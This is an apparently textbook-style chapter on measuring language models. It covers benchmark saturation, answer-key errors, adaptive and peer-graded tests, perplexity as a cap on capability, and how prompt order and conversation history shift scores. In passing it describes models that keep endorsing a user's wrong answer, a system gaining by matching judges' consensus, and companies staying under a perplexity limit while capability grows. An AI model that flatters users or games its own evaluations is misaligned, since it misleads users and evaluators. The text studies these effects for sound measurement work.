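As a model's score rises from 50% to 99%, the error bar on the score shrinks to a fifth of its size, while the error in the ability estimated from it grows fivefold. The curve of score against ability is nearly flat near the top, so the score varies less there and a large gain in ability barely raises it.

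*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) used 47 planning tasks to compare ways of telling an AI agent about its user's preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a perfect score on 35 of the tasks, so it could improve on only 12. Shah calculated the smallest effect that each comparison could reliably detect. Of the three models tested, Claude had the smallest thresholds, but only because most of its results hardly varied. Adding an example of how the user had applied each preference in the past raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.094, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Claude's by only 0.002. Shah concludes that such examples help only when a model has room to improve. That is true on these tasks, but Claude might still benefit from the examples on harder ones.

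If an evaluator accepts an error in ability of up to 0.3, the 100-item benchmark is usable for scores from about 13% to 87%, which correspond to abilities from −1.9 to 1.9. The limit of 0.3 is a choice, like counting a pressure as measurable only when it is at least ten times the noise.

Adding items widens the range slowly. With 1,000 items instead of 100, the usable scores run from about 1% to 99%, and the span of ability grows from 3.9 units to 9.0. The evaluator can also widen the range without adding items by varying their difficulty. If half of the 100 items have a difficulty of −1.5 and half have 1.5, the span grows from 3.9 to about 4.9 units, but the error in the middle of the range rises from 0.20 to 0.26.

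Guessing narrows the range of ability a benchmark can measure by raising the lowest usable score. If every item has four options, the usable scores run only from 50% to 85%, and the span of ability they cover falls from 3.9 units to 2.1. A score of 40% on such a test is therefore a poor measure of ability, even though it is well above the guessing rate of 25%.

### Why decibels do not carry over

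Engineers express dynamic range as a ratio, which needs a true zero, but the zero of the ability scale is arbitrary. In the example, zero is set at the difficulty of the items, so the usable range runs from −1.92 to 1.92. Adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, but the range then runs from 0.08 to 3.92, a ratio of about 50, or 34 decibels. Adding 10 instead gives a ratio of about 1.5, or 3 decibels. The span is 3.85 units in all three cases.

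The number of distinguishable steps in a range does not depend on the scale's zero or unit. In the 100-item example, two models tested independently must differ by 0.55 units in the middle of the range, and by 0.83 at its edges, to be distinguished at the 95% level. About six such steps fit into the usable range, compared with about 2,300 for the pressure sensor, which has a range of 100 kPa and a repeatability limit of 0.044 kPa.

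Some benchmarks record a quantity with a true zero, such as the number of actions a player takes in ARC-AGI-3. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, testers stop a model after it uses five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, and give no extra credit for efficiency beyond 1.15 times the human figure. On a completed level, the score can therefore register efficiencies from 0.2 to 1.15 times the human figure, a range of 5.75 to 1. The ratio is meaningful for the use of actions, but a model that needs half as many actions as another isn't necessarily twice as able.

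### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how many benchmarks can still separate the best models. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems achievable. They call it stagnated if the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, since a new kind of model might score higher.

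Their saturation index uses the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/√[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/m]

R is the gap between the two scores, measured in standard errors, and m is the effective number of items. An index near 1 means the top five scores differ by no more than the noise, and an index near 0 means they are well separated. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high.

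This count depends heavily on m, which they set to the square root of the number of items. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the top five scores run from 87.5% to 92.5%. With m = 32, roughly the square root of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is 7.5 points. The 5-point gap could easily be noise, and the index is 0.64, which makes the benchmark moderately saturated. With m = 1,000, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the gap is 3.7 standard errors and the index is below 0.000001, which makes the same benchmark not saturated at all.

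Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. But a larger test does have a smaller sampling error. A better reason to reduce m would be that errors from the prompt and harness don't shrink as items are added. If each score in the example also had an independent prompt error of 2 points, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points and the index would be 0.08, much closer to the result with the full 1,000 items.

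Using the full number of items also causes a problem. If five equally able models had independent errors, the gap between the best and worst scores would typically be about 1.6 standard errors by chance. That gives an index of about 0.07, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as low saturation even though the benchmark could not tell the models apart.

In the study's sensitivity test, which used the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five classes, although their order changed little (rank correlation 0.92). Using all the items can only lower a benchmark's index, so fewer than 29 benchmarks would probably count as highly saturated. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

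The index also doesn't account for how close the scores are to the ceiling. A benchmark on which five models all scored around 40% would get a high value, although by the study's definition it has stagnated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart in practice.

Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because the formula lowers the index as the number of items grows. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The share that were saturated rose from 42.9% of those released in the past two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

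Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. One example is ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle series from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, but scores on it have since come close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

AI companies use the word "saturates" more loosely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, applies it to the model's scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A benchmark can still separate other models when one scores near 100%. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 98%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 92%, and the other three solved 68%, 54% and 42%. The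 saturation index for these scores is practically zero, even with the square root.

The test still can't separate the top two agents. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two were equally good, three differences would all favour the same agent a quarter of the time. Each agent also attempted the full set only once. A benchmark's usable range can therefore end somewhere between the second-best model and the third.

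### How quickly models cross the range

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the four models it tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so the benchmark could hardly rank them. The table shows the best scores since then on the standard harness. The July figures come from ARC Prize's page on Opus 5 and from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the September figure from ARC Prize, and the November figure from Faisal.

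| Date in 2026 | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Before 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't consist of 100 equal right-or-wrong items, so the limits of 13% and 87% from the earlier example are only a rough guide. By that guide, the record score was below the usable range until late July and near the top of it about four months later.

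Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen more slowly. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 2026 scores are in the part of the scale where differences in ability show most clearly.

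Near either end of the scale, point gains are a poor measure of how fast models are improving. The ARC-AGI-3 record rose by only 7 points from March to mid-July, then by 73 points from mid-July to November. If the score followed the S-shaped curve, these rises would correspond to ability gains of 2.8 and 3.9 units. Ability may therefore have grown much more steadily than the score did, although nobody has shown that ARC-AGI-3 scores follow this curve.

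### A ceiling made of wrong answers

ARC-AGI-3 caps the credit a model can earn for efficiency, much as a pressure sensor clips readings above its range. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the provider adapter, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A later model that needed only a quarter of the actions would get no more credit. ARC Prize has a good reason for the cap, since one lucky shortcut could otherwise distort the average for a whole game. It also keeps the action counts, so it could still tell the two models apart, whereas a clipped sensor loses that information.

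Most benchmarks have some wrong answers in their keys, so near the ceiling a better model can score lower than a weaker one. Suppose the key is wrong for 10 of 100 items. A model that answers every item correctly scores 90%. A weaker model that gets 88 of the other 90 items right, and makes the same mistake as the key on 4 of the 10, scores 92%. An ordinary clipped sensor never reverses the order of two pressures in this way, though some Geiger counters have a comparable fault and read low in very intense radiation.

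Chandra and colleagues found such errors in their own key. They first marked several correct answers from Astra as wrong, then consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems and learned that the errors were in the physicists' solutions. These corrections brought Astra's score to 49 out of 50. The remaining problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution relies on a play on the question's wording. No agent solved it, so Astra may already be at the benchmark's effective ceiling.

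In a calibration, a technician normally checks the sensor against the reference, but in this correction people checked the reference because the model's answers differed from it. This is reasonable as long as experts settle each case on its merits. Rechecking only the items on which the strongest model was marked wrong can still favour that model, because a wrong key that matches its answer will go unnoticed.

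In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six existing benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 of 308 errors to the question or the answer key, 95 to the marking and only 19 to the model. On four of the benchmarks, they looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so these figures don't show how common faults are in general.

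The same selection affects some of the corrected scores. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions. The removals account for the whole rise, since the same number of right answers out of the remaining 116 questions would give 82%. The increase is justified only if the auditors were right that the removed questions were faulty.

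CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems on the theory of solids and similar materials, provides stronger evidence. The physicists audited every problem, repaired 29, removed one and kept the same marking method. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Since only 20 of the original problems were sound, Sol must have received credit on at least a third of the faulty ones to score 61% the first time. Some problems were faulty only because they left out a convention, which a model may guess correctly. A model can therefore score higher than the share of sound problems. Epoch AI's method of rescaling old FrontierMath scores assumes that no model gets credit for a faulty problem, so it could overstate ability.

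On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Sol's score rose even more, from 32.3% to 87.5%, though different testers measured the two scores on different subsets of the problems. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers, so their physicists derived new ones. Sol scored 82.6% against these before any questions were repaired, so most of the gap comes from how the answers were evaluated. Without the official key, it is impossible to tell how much of that part is due to errors in the key.

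Faulty marking can also create false differences between models. PHYBench, another of the six, used a program that compares the form of two expressions. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% on PHYBench, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and Sol 26.5%. Afterwards all three scored between 87% and 91%, with Sol slightly ahead. When scores level off well below 100%, an evaluator should check the key and the marking before concluding that the models have stopped improving.

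### Extending the range

A stricter pass mark lowers scores without extending the range. If an item counts only when a model solves it in all four attempts, a 95% chance of success on each attempt becomes an 81% chance of credit. That is further from the maximum score, but marking the four attempts together gives slightly less information about ability than marking them separately. To measure stronger models, evaluators need harder items with correct answer keys, which become more difficult to write as models overtake the experts who check the items.

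Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks on a single scale, so that a new one can take over where an old one saturates. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, with a single ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one, and both have a slope of 1. The model's ability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 4 units harder. A later model that scores 73% on the new benchmark is then 5 units above the old benchmark's difficulty. It would score 99.3% on the old benchmark and be almost impossible to tell from its rivals there.

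The link depends on models tested on both benchmarks, which often score near the top of one and the bottom of the other, where ability estimates have the largest errors. If each benchmark in the example has 100 items, a single linking model estimates the 4-unit gap with a standard error of 0.44. Ten such models would reduce this to about 0.14 if their errors were independent, but errors accumulate when several benchmarks are linked in a chain.

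A more serious objection is that the index assumes a single ability. If the old benchmark tests science and the new one tests programming, a model trained mainly for programming will seem to have improved at everything. Perrier's doubt about whether a single scale of capability exists applies to this index. The index is still sensible for following broad progress over several years, but not for settling small differences between models with different strengths.

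METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the length of a task as its scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts 50% success. Time has a true zero, so a horizon of four hours is twice as long as one of two hours, though it does not necessarily represent twice the ability. The scale also has no maximum score.

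The tasks still have a maximum length. Suppose the longest tasks in the set take people 8 hours and a model completes 80% of them, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the odds fall to a quarter with each doubling of task length, the horizon is 16 hours. If they halve with each doubling, it is 32 hours, and if they fall by about 30%, it is 128 hours. Results on shorter tasks help to estimate the rate of decline, but they provide little evidence about it if the model completes nearly all of those tasks. Measuring a longer horizon well requires longer tasks, which means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on them.

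Adaptive testing chooses each item based on the model's answers so far, as some computerised exams for people do. An item is most informative when the model has about a 50% chance of solving it. To reach an error of 0.3 in estimated ability with items like those in the example, an evaluator needs 45 items at that level of difficulty, 234 if the model solves 95% of them, and more than 1,100 if it solves 99%. Adaptive testing can therefore use far fewer items, but only if the item bank contains items that are hard enough.

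Adaptive testing also relies on difficulties estimated from earlier models, which may be wrong for a new one. If two models receive different items, their results can't be compared item by item, so the evaluator loses the advantage of pairing. Adaptive testing would also select the most informative questions, which Parupudi found are the most sensitive to the harness.

Models can also set and mark each other's tests, so that the difficulty rises as the models improve. In *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), each model writes five short texts with blanks. For each text, it also writes five sets of words to fill the blanks, and each set must make the text a true description of a different subject. For example, a text about a navigator that follows a gradient can describe a bacterium, a climber or an ant. The other models rate the results from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, beauty and other qualities,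 alongside a reference entry whose rating is fixed at 7.

With no answer key, Nordfors judges factual accuracy by subtracting each judge's average from that judge's ratings and finding the single pattern that best explains what is left. Judges who follow the pattern closely count as competent, and texts that rate highly on it count as accurate. The five models with the highest totals form a council that issues the official ratings. If a model clearly surpasses the reference entry, its entry becomes the new reference.

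Across twelve models, the ratings correlated at 0.98 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, the set of science questions. This is impressive for a test with no answer key, but the models ranged from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a wide spread of ability makes a high correlation easier to get. More importantly, the correlation shows agreement only within the range where GPQA-Diamond can already tell models apart, so it is not evidence about the stronger models that the game is supposed to measure.

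The game's resolution is also limited. Nordfors reports that only two of the eleven neighbouring pairs in the ranking were clearly separated, and that one council member's rating as a judge of facts was 4.68, 3.81 and 0.01 in three runs. Turning on the models' reasoning made no clear difference to their factual ratings, although Anthropic reports that it adds about 5 points on GPQA-Diamond. Nordfors takes this as a sign that the game draws on stored knowledge. If so, it does not measure reasoning ability, which matters a great deal in current models.

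The game's most serious weakness is that it treats agreement as truth. In one of Nordfors's checks, an artificial judge that followed the consensus but reversed a fifth of its verdicts lost most of its competence rating. The game would penalise a model in the same way for being right where all its judges were wrong. The physicists' answer key at first penalised Astra like this, but experts could work through the calculation and correct the key. The game has no such outside check. Nordfors also accepts that a system trained to do well in the game could gain by trying to match the consensus.

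Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it needs no test questions or answer key. Lower is better. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4. In general, perplexity is exp(−L), where L is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities given to the correct tokens. A long text has millions of tokens, so the sampling error is tiny. The scale has a lower limit because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows exactly where it is.

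In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity still falls as models improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures that the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

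Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more capable. Perplexity also depends on the choice of text and on how each model splits it into tokens, and a company could lower its model's perplexity by training on similar text.

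Kaplan's objection seems to rule out using perplexity alone as a limit on capability. It matters less if a company only wants to compare successive base models, before reinforcement learning, on the same unpublished text. Perplexity probably has a wider usable range for that purpose than any set of questions.

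## Does the order of the material in a prompt change the score?

Rearranging the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't change which one is right, so it shouldn't change the score. For recent models, it usually moves the total score by only a point or two, but it changes the models' answers to many individual questions. On tasks where a model has to take account of a long list, the order of the list can move the score by 40 points or more. Order is better classed as an influence quantity, like the wording of the prompt, than as a source of hysteresis, although its effect resembles hysteresis because the reading depends on what came before.

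### Answer options

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four small models 1,140 questions from MMLU, the test of academic and professional subjects, at a temperature of zero. They showed each question with its options in four rotations: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model changed its choice of option between rotations. Positional imbalance is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the four positions of the right answer. The last column gives the share of 100 questions on which the answer changed when they sent each question four times in the same order.

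| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Positional imbalance | Changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 points | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 points | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 points | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 points | 10% |

Run-to-run noise therefore explains few of these flips. Noise matters more when the models reason before answering. Llama's flip rate was 53% with reasoning, but its answers to 27% of the questions also changed when the questions were repeated. Qwen's rates were 34% and 21%, so noise could account for half or more of the flips in both models.

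Many of these changes cancel in the total score, as with run-to-run noise. Suppose an evaluator picks a random rotation for each question. Even if every question that flips has a 50% chance of a right answer, the choice of rotations gives Llama's score a standard deviation of only √(0.547 × 0.25/1,140), or 1.1 points. For GPT-4.1 mini, it is 0.7 points.

Hanna and Feng's main finding is that accuracy, flip rate and positional imbalance can change independently. Reasoning left Llama's flip rate almost unchanged but cut its imbalance from 5.6 points to 0.8, so its answers still varied but without favouring a position. When GPT-4.1 mini first answered in its own words without seeing the options, then matched its answer to one of them, its flip rate fell from 20% to 13% and its accuracy did not change significantly. Using simple text-matching software instead of the model for the second step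 brought the flip rate to zero but lowered accuracy to 47%, so a low flip rate is not evidence of a good test.

Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to order. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, GPT-6 Luna scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher with the options in their original order than with them shuffled. The model may have seen the original order in training, or that order may have happened to suit its strong position bias. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports that this sensitivity also tends to grow with the number of options and over a series of decisions.

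### Worked examples

A prompt may include a few worked examples, each a sample question with its answer, before the real question. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tested whether the order of these examples affects accuracy. They gave models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families four film reviews labelled positive or negative, and asked them to label others. Across the 24 possible orders of the four examples, a model's accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is the guessing rate, to more than 85%.

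No order worked well across all the models. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders for a mid-sized GPT-3 and the largest one had a correlation of only 0.05. In most of the failures, the model gave nearly every review the same label. With the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across orders was only 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on separating subjective from objective sentences.

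More recent measurements are much smaller. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, each with ten sets of examples in ten orders. Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples produced 2.3. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to the order than to the choice of examples. These figures include run-to-run noise, which can reach 2.2 points on a 500-question test like this one, so the effect of order alone may be smaller.

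They also found that an evaluator can pick a nearly optimal order by trying up to 128 orders on a separate set of questions. But the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than average on another. A score obtained this way measures the model with a tuned prompt, so comparing models is fair only if every model gets the same tuning.

### Long lists

People also give a model hundreds of reviews or messages at once and ask for a single conclusion. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 15 models on five tasks of this kind. Each prompt contained 2,000 short items, and the model had to say which of two labels, such as positive or negative, was more common. One label always applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900. Each task used the same items in seven different arrangements.

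Each model scored at least 40 points higher with its best arrangement of the items than with its worst. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70 for GPT-5.4 nano and about 90 for Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally scored highest when the items with the majority label came first, and over half scored lowest when those items were in the middle. Two models ran out of tokens on about 90% of attempts, so their gaps are weak evidence that order affects the score.

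Comparing the best and worst of seven arrangements exaggerates the gap. Each arrangement had about 30 runs, except the random one, which had 90. If the runs were independent, chance alone could produce a gap of around 20 points. But Gemini's gap was 40 points on all three selections of items, which would be unlikely by chance, and chance can't explain a gap of 90.

The items were easy, because Chen and colleagues kept only those that two of the models had classified correctly on their own. A model that judged each item independently with 90% accuracy would get the majority wrong about once in a billion attempts. Most of the models evidently did not judge each item. The researchers read 222 records of reasoning that led to wrong answers, and in 72% of them the model mainly worked through items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200.

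A limit of 20,000 tokens, or ten per item, may have encouraged models to skip items. With a limit of 100,000, one model finished more often but remained very sensitive to order. Telling models to process every item didn't reliably help either. The order effect remained with only 100 items, even though the reasoning covered nearly all of them, so skipping is probably not the whole explanation.

Shuffling the list can hide this failure. If the items were in random order, a model that labelled only the first 200, all correctly, would identify the right majority about 92% of the time, but it would always be wrong if all 900 minority items came first.

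### Irrelevant text

Like reordering a prompt, putting meaningless text before a question tests whether a model's answer depends on something that should make no difference, though it adds material instead of rearranging it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using each of ten passages twice. Most of the models answered without reasoning, and the rest used their lowest reasoning setting.

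The average score of GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and that of GPT-5.4 by at most 2.1. Changes on individual questions were larger, but they went in both directions and offset one another in the averages. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4's chance of success on a question changed by an average of 4.6 points, and on the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by 26. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 2.4 and 10. Some average scores changed more. For example, a small Gemini model's score rose by 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond.

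These figures have an estimated noise floor subtracted, which lowers them considerably. If a model has a 50% chance on a question, two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 points on average through luck alone. Selecting the worst tenth of questions also selects the unluckiest ones. To estimate the floor, Zhang and colleagues drew both sets at random from the attempts without extra text and calculated the same statistics, which they then subtracted. Real changes and chance partly cancel, so subtracting the whole floor probably understates the effect a little.

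The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation between models of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. An evaluator therefore can't remove a fixed list of fragile questions and expect the rest to be stable for every model. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its performance on that question would change, but not in which direction. Even ten tokens of nonsense had an effect, though mostly on different questions from those affected by 10,000 tokens.

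When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its average change on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and the drop on the worst tenth shrank from 20 points to 6. The problem may therefore be smaller for current models in normal use than in the main results.

### Why position matters

Researchers have proposed several causes, which probably act together. One is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one, depending partly on position. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each list item affected three models' answers by calculating how much a tiny change in the item would change the output. Items in the middle generally had less effect than those at the ends. Qwen3-4B, which relied most on the beginning, was right every time when the majority came first and almost never when it came in the middle or last. The method measures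 only the output's sensitivity to each item, so it doesn't prove that weak attention caused the errors.

A model may also prefer a label, such as the letter A, regardless of the text beside it. Each label normally appears in the same position, so the effects of label and position are hard to separate. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions, found that the bias depended mainly on position and less on the label. An older experiment with GPT-3.5 suggests the opposite. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, used 300 simple maths questions whose right answer was always D, and swapped options A and B. Option B accounted for 60% of the wrong answers when it came second and 61% when it came first, so the preference stayed with the option. The wrong answers that A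 lost went to C, and accuracy was 59.7% both times.

Order probably also matters because most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so they can't use later options when processing an earlier one. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Curse of Verbalization* that models also tend to use facts in the order in which they appear. They had GPT-4o rewrite maths problems to present the facts in the order the solution needed them, and models generally solved more of the rewritten problems than of the originals.

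Part of that gain may have come from clearer wording, since GPT-4o also rewrote the problems with the facts in reverse order, and in two of the tests scores on those versions were slightly higher than on the originals. Putting the facts in solution order also hints at the method, which may make the problem easier. If so, reordering the facts changes the test item itself, not only the score.

### Why this is not hysteresis

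The pressure sensor gave two different readings when exactly 50 kPa was applied both times. Two prompts with the same options in a different order are different inputs, because they are different sequences of tokens. An ordinary call also keeps nothing from the calls before it.

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini whether a son who builds Lego castles or a daughter who designs Lego gardens was smarter. They made two parallel calls while logged out, swapping the order of the options, and the model chose the son once and the daughter once. Neither call could have affected the other, but two calls are too few to show that order was responsible, because the model might have given different answers to the same prompt.

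A proper test would send the material in order X, then in order Y, then in order X again. If the model had hysteresis, its two answers to X could differ systematically, as the two readings at 50 kPa did. Hanna and Feng's repeat runs come close to this test. The first answer to each question came from the main experiment, which also included the other three rotations, and the later answers came from fresh requests. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer all four times on all 100 questions, although rotating the options changed its answer to a fifth of the questions in the full set.

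A model builds up internal values as it reads, so its processing of option B depends on whether it has already read option A. This is a kind of dependence on history, but it is limited to a single reading, and all of the history is in the text the evaluator supplied, whereas the sensor's history is in its diaphragm. The evaluator can therefore send the different orders in any sequence, or all at once, without one affecting another. Earlier turns of a conversation are a harder case because they include the model's own replies.

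Order is therefore an influence quantity whenever changing it does not change the task, as with answer options and lists where only the totals matter.

### Averaging over orders

Some instrument errors can be cancelled by turning the device round and taking a second reading. For example, an electronic level that always reads 0.3° too high shows 1.3° on a 1.0° slope, and −0.7° when turned end for end. Turning the level changes the sign of the slope but not of the error, so half the difference between the readings is the true slope, 1.0°.

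Rotating answer options works in a similar way. Suppose a model's score for option i in position j is cᵢ + sⱼ, where c reflects the content and s the preference for a position. Over four rotations, every option occupies every position once, so its average score is cᵢ plus the same constant. The option with the highest c therefore has the highest average, regardless of the model's position preference.

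Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested whether averaging over rotations of the answer options removes the effect of their order in *Bits or permutations?*, using two small Qwen3 models and 1,200 questions. They averaged each option's probability over four rotations, did the same with the options in reverse order, and compared the two results. The smaller model's choice differed between single orders on 42% of questions and between the two averages on 19%. For the larger model, averaging reduced the disagreement from 28% to 15%. Rotation keeps the options in the same circular sequence, so it can't remove an effect of which option follows which. Averaging over all 24 orders of four options would remove it, but ten options have more than 3.6 million orders.

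Averaging works less well when the evaluator sees only the chosen letters. If a model picks position A in all four rotations, each option gets one vote, so they tie. This happened with a compressed model in one of Khan and colleagues' examples, although its average probabilities still favoured the right option by 0.38 to 0.24. Hanna and Feng had to use votes because they lacked full access to the probabilities. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, voting corrected 28 answers but made 25 right answers wrong, and it took four times as many requests. For Llama, it corrected 98 and made 66 wrong. Voting also changes the object being measured, as it did with the repeated photographs of a road marking, so an evaluator who wants to measure the model alone has to average the scores from the separate orders instead.

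Averaging scores over the four rotations of the answer options adds little precision on a benchmark like this one. GPT-4.1 mini's score on 1,140 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points as an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions. Running all four rotations would lower that to 0.9 at best, while using the same number of requests on new questions would lower it to 0.6. Shuffling the options separately for each question requires no extra requests and prevents a model from gaining an advantage because many right answers happen to be in the position it tends to pick.

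Neither method removes clues in the options themselves. The study of legal questions tested whether models could pick the right answer without seeing the question, and placed that answer in each position in turn. Average scores across these positions were within about 2 points of the scores from a single order, so position explained little of the models' success.

An average over orders also doesn't show how many answers flipped. If one model gets the same half of the questions right in every order, and another gets each question right in half the orders, both average 50%. Someone who asks each question once can learn in advance which of the first model's answers to trust, but not which of the second's. An evaluator who has already run four rotations can report the flip rate alongside the average without further runs, and four repeats of one order on a sample of questions would show how much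 of the flipping is noise.

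## Does a model show hysteresis within a conversation?

Several language models keep favouring a wrong answer after a user has insisted on it and then withdrawn it. A pressure sensor shows similar hysteresis when it still reads high after the pressure has dropped. However, none of the studies below put a model's answers through the full hysteresis test that a sensor would get, and the comparison depends on whether "the input" means the user's latest message or the whole conversation.

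### A two-way sweep

To show hysteresis, an evaluator would raise some condition step by step within a conversation, lower it again through the same steps, and compare the readings at equal levels. The readings have to differ by more than the repeatability limit, which the difference between two identical runs should exceed only 5% of the time.

Suppose the condition is how firmly a user backs a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. At level 0 the user only asks the question. At level 1 she says the wrong answer might be right, at level 2 she is fairly sure of it, and at level 3 she is certain. The evaluator takes 100 conversations, one per question, through levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The reading at each step is the share of questions on which the model gives the user's wrong answer.

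| Level | Rising | Falling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| 1 | 12% | 35% | 23 points |
| 2 | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| 3 | 60% | | |

If repeating the whole exercise gives each reading a standard deviation of 2 points, the repeatability limit is 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points, and all three gaps exceed it.

The evaluator has to repeat whole conversations to get that standard deviation. Each reply becomes part of the transcript, so a chance difference in the second turn can affect the seventh. Repeating only the last question of one saved transcript would miss this variation, which can be large. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026), GPT-4o mini received its own output as input for 30 steps. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of similar texts about 35% of the time.

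She also needs a second set of conversations that stay at level 0 for all seven turns. If the share of wrong answers in these rises from 5% to 8%, then 3 points of the 15-point gap at level 0 come from the length of the conversation or from asking the question repeatedly. Holding each level for several turns would show whether the gap closes by itself. If it does, the model is only slow to respond, like a sensor that has not settled.

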